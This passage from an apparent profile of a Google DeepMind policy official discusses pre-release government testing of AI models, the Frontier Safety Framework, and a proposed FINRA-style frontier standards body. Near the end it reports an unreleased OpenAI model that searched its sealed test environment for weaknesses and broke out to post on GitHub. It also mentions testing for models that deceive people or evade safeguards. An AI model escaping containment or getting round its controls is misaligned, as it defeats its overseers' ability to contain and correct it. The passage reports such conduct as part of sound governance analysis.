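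Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have some or all of the safeguards removed. A finished model will usually refuse to explain how to make a dangerous virus, and a tester who sees only the refusal can't tell whether the model is able to explain it. If it is, anyone who gets around the safeguards can get the explanation. CAISI can also test in classified settings, where specialists can compare a model's output with secret information. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models.

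That is a good record for a voluntary system, and compulsion would arguably make it worse, because a company that expects a penalty for every bad result has a reason to hand over only what the law requires. But Google would still decide what to do about a dangerous result. If CAISI found, a week before launch, that a new Gemini model could break into the software of most banks, it could warn Google and the rest of the government, but Google could add safeguards, postpone the launch or go ahead. The agreement as NIST describes it supports only "voluntary product improvements", and the British memorandum gives UK AISI no power to stop a release either.

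Voluntary access therefore informs governments much better than it restrains companies. It is also least dependable when a company is in a hurry, as Google was with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 2023, Larter argued on Microsoft's behalf for licences that would have made testing a condition of release. Microsoft has now accepted the same voluntary arrangement as its rivals. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Microsoft, Google and xAI would also submit models to UK AISI before release, but it describes only Microsoft's British terms.

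Larter's team encourages governments to adopt the lab's AI, and he also leads its efforts to influence how those governments regulate it. Combining the two has practical benefits, since officials who use a system learn its faults, and the same people at the company can answer their questions. But a minister who wants Gemini in schools may be reluctant to quarrel with Google over a late safety report. Britain's DSIT has the same problem, because it promotes the use of AI and is also responsible for UK AISI. The memorandum deals with conflicts of interest only in government purchasing, so it has no safeguard against either side trading weaker oversight for better access. There is no evidence that either has done so.

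Google has since moved some of its safety work closer to its lobbyists. In late August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that an AI responsibility team of about 90 people would move from the lab to the global affairs organisation in early September. Some inside the company feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot dangers in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a concern about losing access. The change brings Google closer to the arrangement Larter knew at Microsoft. It is unclear whether his team moved too.

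## Larter on regulation and international rules in 2026

Larter's most detailed public remarks on regulation since joining Google DeepMind come from the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. He gave two interviews and sat on a panel there, the same week the company announced its Indian partnership. He spoke for his employer each time, but in his own words.

### Near-term harms, extreme risks and different laws

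In the interview that Infinity Compliance reposted, the interviewer asked how Larter weighed the harms of today's AI against longer-term threats to human existence. Larter wouldn't rank them, saying he saw "a little bit of a danger in segmenting different risks." He said the same steps should apply to all of them: finding out what a system can and can't do, studying with partners how it affects people in practice, and then testing for problems and reducing them. His examples ranged from child safety and weak performance in some languages to AI helping someone carry out a cyberattack or create a biological weapon.

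This is a sensible method, but it doesn't answer the question. A lab has a limited number of testers, and the time they spend testing Gemini's Tamil leaves less for testing its knowledge of virology. Larter was more willing to choose in 2023, when he told a Canadian audience that he put harms from particular uses first.

The interviewer also asked when a model becomes "frontier". Larter gave his usual definition, the most advanced systems "at any one point", which changes as the technology advances. He agreed that a legal definition mattered but thought it was easy to get caught up in semantics. The definition has practical consequences for developers, who have to know before they release a model whether the rules apply.

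Larter said that governments everywhere were all trying to use AI across their economies while dealing with its risks. He said the EU had moved first and "a little bit further", the US was taking a slightly different approach, and California and New York now had their own rules for frontier models. He didn't say which approach he preferred.

Google has been blunter. When it agreed in 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, it warned that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development and use of AI. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google's concerns: demands that go beyond existing copyright law, slow approvals and the disclosure of trade secrets. Google has since signed a second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, as Massin (2026) announced in July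 in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. Larter is not known to have commented on either code.

In its June 2026 policy paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google says it has supported state laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but it wants the federal government to take the lead on national security. Larter's remarks in February are compatible with that position, though he didn't ask for federal rules to replace state ones.

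He did welcome the summit's attention to standard ways of testing systems for risks and reducing those risks "before a system goes into the world". He didn't say whether the tests should be compulsory or who should run them. In 2023, on Microsoft's behalf, he had answered both questions by asking for licences.

He was vaguer about what the summits achieve. When the interviewer asked which mechanisms were turning their promises into policy, Larter replied that regular global discussion was important. He praised India for drawing attention to access and to languages, and was pleased that Switzerland and then the United Arab Emirates would host the next meetings. He could have given a better answer by citing the Seoul summit in 2024, where companies promised to publish safety frameworks. He said in the same interview that such frameworks were becoming standard. But six months before the interview,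 British parliamentarians had accused his employer of a breach of trust over the Seoul promises.

In the second interview, with Sanjay Puri for the podcast *CAIO Connect*, Larter said that governments should "lead and use the technology themselves", so that AI isn't something that only happens outside government. The American Bazaar's write-up presents him as arguing that governments must take the lead on AI, but the quotation is a narrower argument for adopting it, which his team's partnerships also promote. On oversight, he said that no single group could manage the transition alone, and that industry, government, civil society and universities would have to share what they know. He also said that improving AI in Indian languages was right and made business sense.

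### Standards for agents

Larter was more specific on the panel, which the White House organised on 20 February with officials and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The transcript in Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026) misspells his surname as "Lauder" but gives his correct title. The panel discussed agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a holiday.

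Larter distinguished standards that let systems work together from standards for testing whether they are reliable and secure. He mostly discussed the first kind. Two agents from different companies often can't communicate unless a programmer writes special code for the pair. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol gives each agent what he called a "digitized clipboard" to share, listing its identity, abilities and goals, how it takes in data, and what security it requires. A second Google protocol does a similar job between agents and the websites and payment systems they use.

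Larter argued for standards with examples from history. In the early 1990s people thought it insane to put a credit card number on the internet, and they were more or less right while messages travelled unencrypted. The HTTPS standard then encrypted traffic between browsers and websites, and online shopping took off. Agreed units such as volts and amperes similarly helped electricity by making it possible to build a fuse that cuts the current at a set level. As an example of failed standardisation, he cited the plug adapters that much of the audience had packed for the trip.

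Microsoft's 2018 book for governments, which Larter had promoted, made nearly the same case, that rules create trust and trust spreads the technology. The HTTPS example also has a limit he didn't mention. Encryption stops a thief from reading a card number on its way to a shop, but it doesn't make the shop honest. Similarly, a bank's agent can learn from a clipboard whose agent it is dealing with, but not whether that agent will behave. Governments and companies need the testing standards to judge that, and he said much less about those. He returned to standards with Allen in an episode of CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast* dated 6 March, which covered who writes them and how they relate to the EU's AI Act.

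### The Frontier Safety Framework and the Frontier Model Forum

Google DeepMind's own testing follows its Frontier Safety Framework, which Larter described in India as a "monitoring mechanism". The lab first decides which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need special protection, and calls these thresholds critical capability levels. It then tests its models as they develop, to get a warning before one reaches a threshold. If a model reaches one, the lab has to respond with safeguards against misuse and tighter security, so that nobody can steal the model and remove the safeguards. Larter mentioned biological weapons, cybersecurity and abilities that might make it hard for people to keep managing the systems safely.

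If tests showed that a new Gemini model could guide a beginner through the difficult steps of growing a dangerous virus, Google DeepMind might train the model to refuse such requests, add a second program to block any dangerous answers it still gave, and cut the number of staff who can copy the model. The lab sets the threshold, runs the test and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The framework, first published in 2024, had reached version 3.1 by June 2026. Larter said it would keep changing because AI governance is "never going to be a solved problem".

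The Frontier Model Forum lets companies compare such practices. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, when Larter was still at Microsoft, and he now sits on its board. According to the Ditchley Foundation, it works on best practice for testing AI and reducing its risks. Because it is an industry group, governments are free to ignore its advice. Google would like that advice to carry more weight, and suggests in its June paper that a new American regulator could base some of its safety rules on the Forum's guidelines.

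Larter discussed the Forum on *Scaling Laws* on 2 June. He and Frazier also talked about international coordination after a recent US-China summit, how policy is made inside AI companies, and the need to train more people for AI policy work. The published summary lists these subjects but doesn't give his views on them. The episode came out on the day President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to models before release. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called the order his administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI.

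### The frontier standards body

Google published its paper three weeks later, on 25 June, and Walker (2026) introduced it in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. Hassabis published a personal essay on 14 July. The paper and the essay both proposed an industry-funded frontier standards body that a federal agency would oversee. Larter has made no known statement on the idea, so it can be attributed only to his employer, although his job includes the lab's work on American regulation.

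The main model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. A contributor to Lawfare had proposed a FINRA for AI in April, before Google made the comparison. The model is attractive because a private body can pay the salaries that AI experts command and rewrite its tests every few months, which a government department would struggle to do.

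The two versions differ a good deal. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wants the body to test the models themselves. Labs would voluntarily hand over their models "up to 30 days before release". "Up to" is weak wording, since a lab that handed over its model two days before release would comply. The body would test for cyber and biological abilities, and for whether the model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. It would eventually use its own secret tests, so that labs couldn't train their models to pass. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US.

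Google's paper proposes lighter requirements at first. A developer would publish its own safety framework and, before each major release, attest to the body that it had followed it. Independent auditors would carry out yearly "procedural" audits, which check whether a company kept its own rules, so a company with weak rules could pass. Tougher audits against common standards would come later. The audit reports would be confidential, so the parliamentarians who wanted the names of Gemini's outside testers, with dates, would learn little from them. A company could also respond to criticisms before the auditor finished the report.

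Hassabis also says the body could coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". Google's proposals for frontier models contain nothing like this. Federal oversight would be important for this, because rivals who agree among themselves to hold back their products risk breaking competition law. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, or what would happen to a lab that refused.

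The idea quickly won support from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and favorable comments from Sam Altman and Elon Musk, according to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026). Days after the essay came out, the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) said Hassabis would go to Washington to lobby for his version, and he told Axios he wanted the body running before the end of the year. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In late October, a task force under Jay Clayton was still working out how the government should deal with AI developers.

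### Objections and replies

Critics worry most that the companies would control a body they pay for, and FINRA's record gives them evidence. Kahn cites a former FINRA head of enforcement who thinks its fines are so low that some large brokers would rather pay them than comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". It labelled none in the first year, although a consultancy found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us ...*, concludes from financial history that such bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

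Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, answered this objection on *Scaling Laws* in July, in a discussion of whether the plan was a way for big companies to keep out competitors (Frazier and Walker, 2026). Walker agreed that the designers should learn from the faults of earlier bodies, including how they choose their boards, but said that only people at the cutting edge could keep the standards up to date. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) similarly argues that frontier AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rule-making. This is a good reason to hire experts, but a poor argument for letting companies help run the body. FINRA also has thousands of member firms, while a frontier body might have fewer than ten, so the frontier body could lose a large part of its budget if one angry member left.

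Frazier also asked whether such a body would be constitutional, though he didn't put the question to Walker. The question arises because American law limits how far Congress can give public powers to private organisations. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that FINRA already has the equivalent of administrative law judges. Google's answer is presumably that the federal agency would have an "ultimate veto" over what the body does.

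Kahn also quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted a precise plan for making them compulsory. Hassabis says only that compulsory rules "could quickly follow". The delay matters because, until testing is compulsory, Google could still release a model before giving it to Britain's testers, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025.

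Tests before release also miss models that a company never releases. In a comment quoted in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Eli Tyre pointed out that a lab could use its best model only internally, to build even stronger ones. Such models can do harm without reaching a customer. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its sealed test environment, then broke out to follow an instruction to post a result on the public site GitHub. An October proposal from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation would partly address this problem by making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

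Foreign developers are another difficulty. Hassabis would apply the tests to frontier models from any country, open or closed, and foreign companies would submit to them because they wanted American customers. Google adds a second incentive by suggesting that other governments could agree to accept the body's approval automatically, so that a company could enter several markets after one set of checks. Larter had wanted compatible rules for years, but in 2023 he thought Britain could lead the work, whereas under Google's plan other countries would follow an American standard. Walker defended this by arguing that most leading AI companies are American and that work with other countries could go on in parallel.

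Market access is a strong incentive for a company that sells its model as a service, but a much weaker one for a company that lets anyone download its model, since Americans could get copies from abroad whether or not the body approved. Kahn notes that it does nothing about a model that a government builds for its own army. In the voluntary stage, a foreign lab that skipped the tests would lose only what Hassabis calls the "prestige" of being a Frontier Lab.

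### The standards body and the licences of 2023

Larter's old proposal at Microsoft and his new employer's plans deal with the same models in different ways:

| | Microsoft's licences, 2023 | Hassabis's version, 2026 | Google's version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A government agency | The standards body, under federal oversight | The developer attests; the body and auditors check |
| When | Before release, with monitoring afterwards | Before release; voluntary, then compulsory | Attestation before release, audits every year |
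| Models covered | Those more capable than the models of 2023 | Those above benchmark scores that the body updates | At first, those above a fixed amount of training computation; later, those with dangerous abilities |
| Data centres | Need a licence | No licence | No licence |
| Small firms | Exempt below the frontier | Exempt below the frontier | Exempt below the frontier |

In its compulsory stage, Hassabis's plan would in effect be a licensing regime, because a company would need the body's approval to put a frontier model on the American market. But the body would be private, which seems to matter politically. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, generally opposes licensing, yet he told people that this idea had merit.

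Google's version is closer to the self-assessment with later checks that Meta's Rob Sherman wanted in 2023 instead of licences. It also fits Baroness Harding's comparison with company accounts, since one of Google's examples is the American body that oversees company auditors. Nadella's support for Hassabis suggests that Microsoft also no longer insists on a government licence.

One part of the old three-layer approach survives. Google would leave everyday uses of AI mostly to existing laws, amended where necessary, much as Larter wanted existing regulators to handle applications. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that this division lets Google influence which harms get special attention. The division also seems to conflict with Larter's warning in February about segmenting risks, since Google says in its paper that frontier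 AI and everyday AI pose different risks and need different regulation. The two positions are compatible if he meant only that every risk deserves the same careful testing, whatever law applies to it.

The burden on small firms depends on how the threshold changes, as it did with Microsoft's licences. Google would first set the threshold at 10^26 calculations in training, roughly three months' work for 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which few small firms could afford. It then wants to replace this with a test of whether a model can seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A start-up whose model met that test would have to join the body and do the paperwork, but Hassabis's benchmarks could rise as the most advanced models improve, so the start-up might be exempt.
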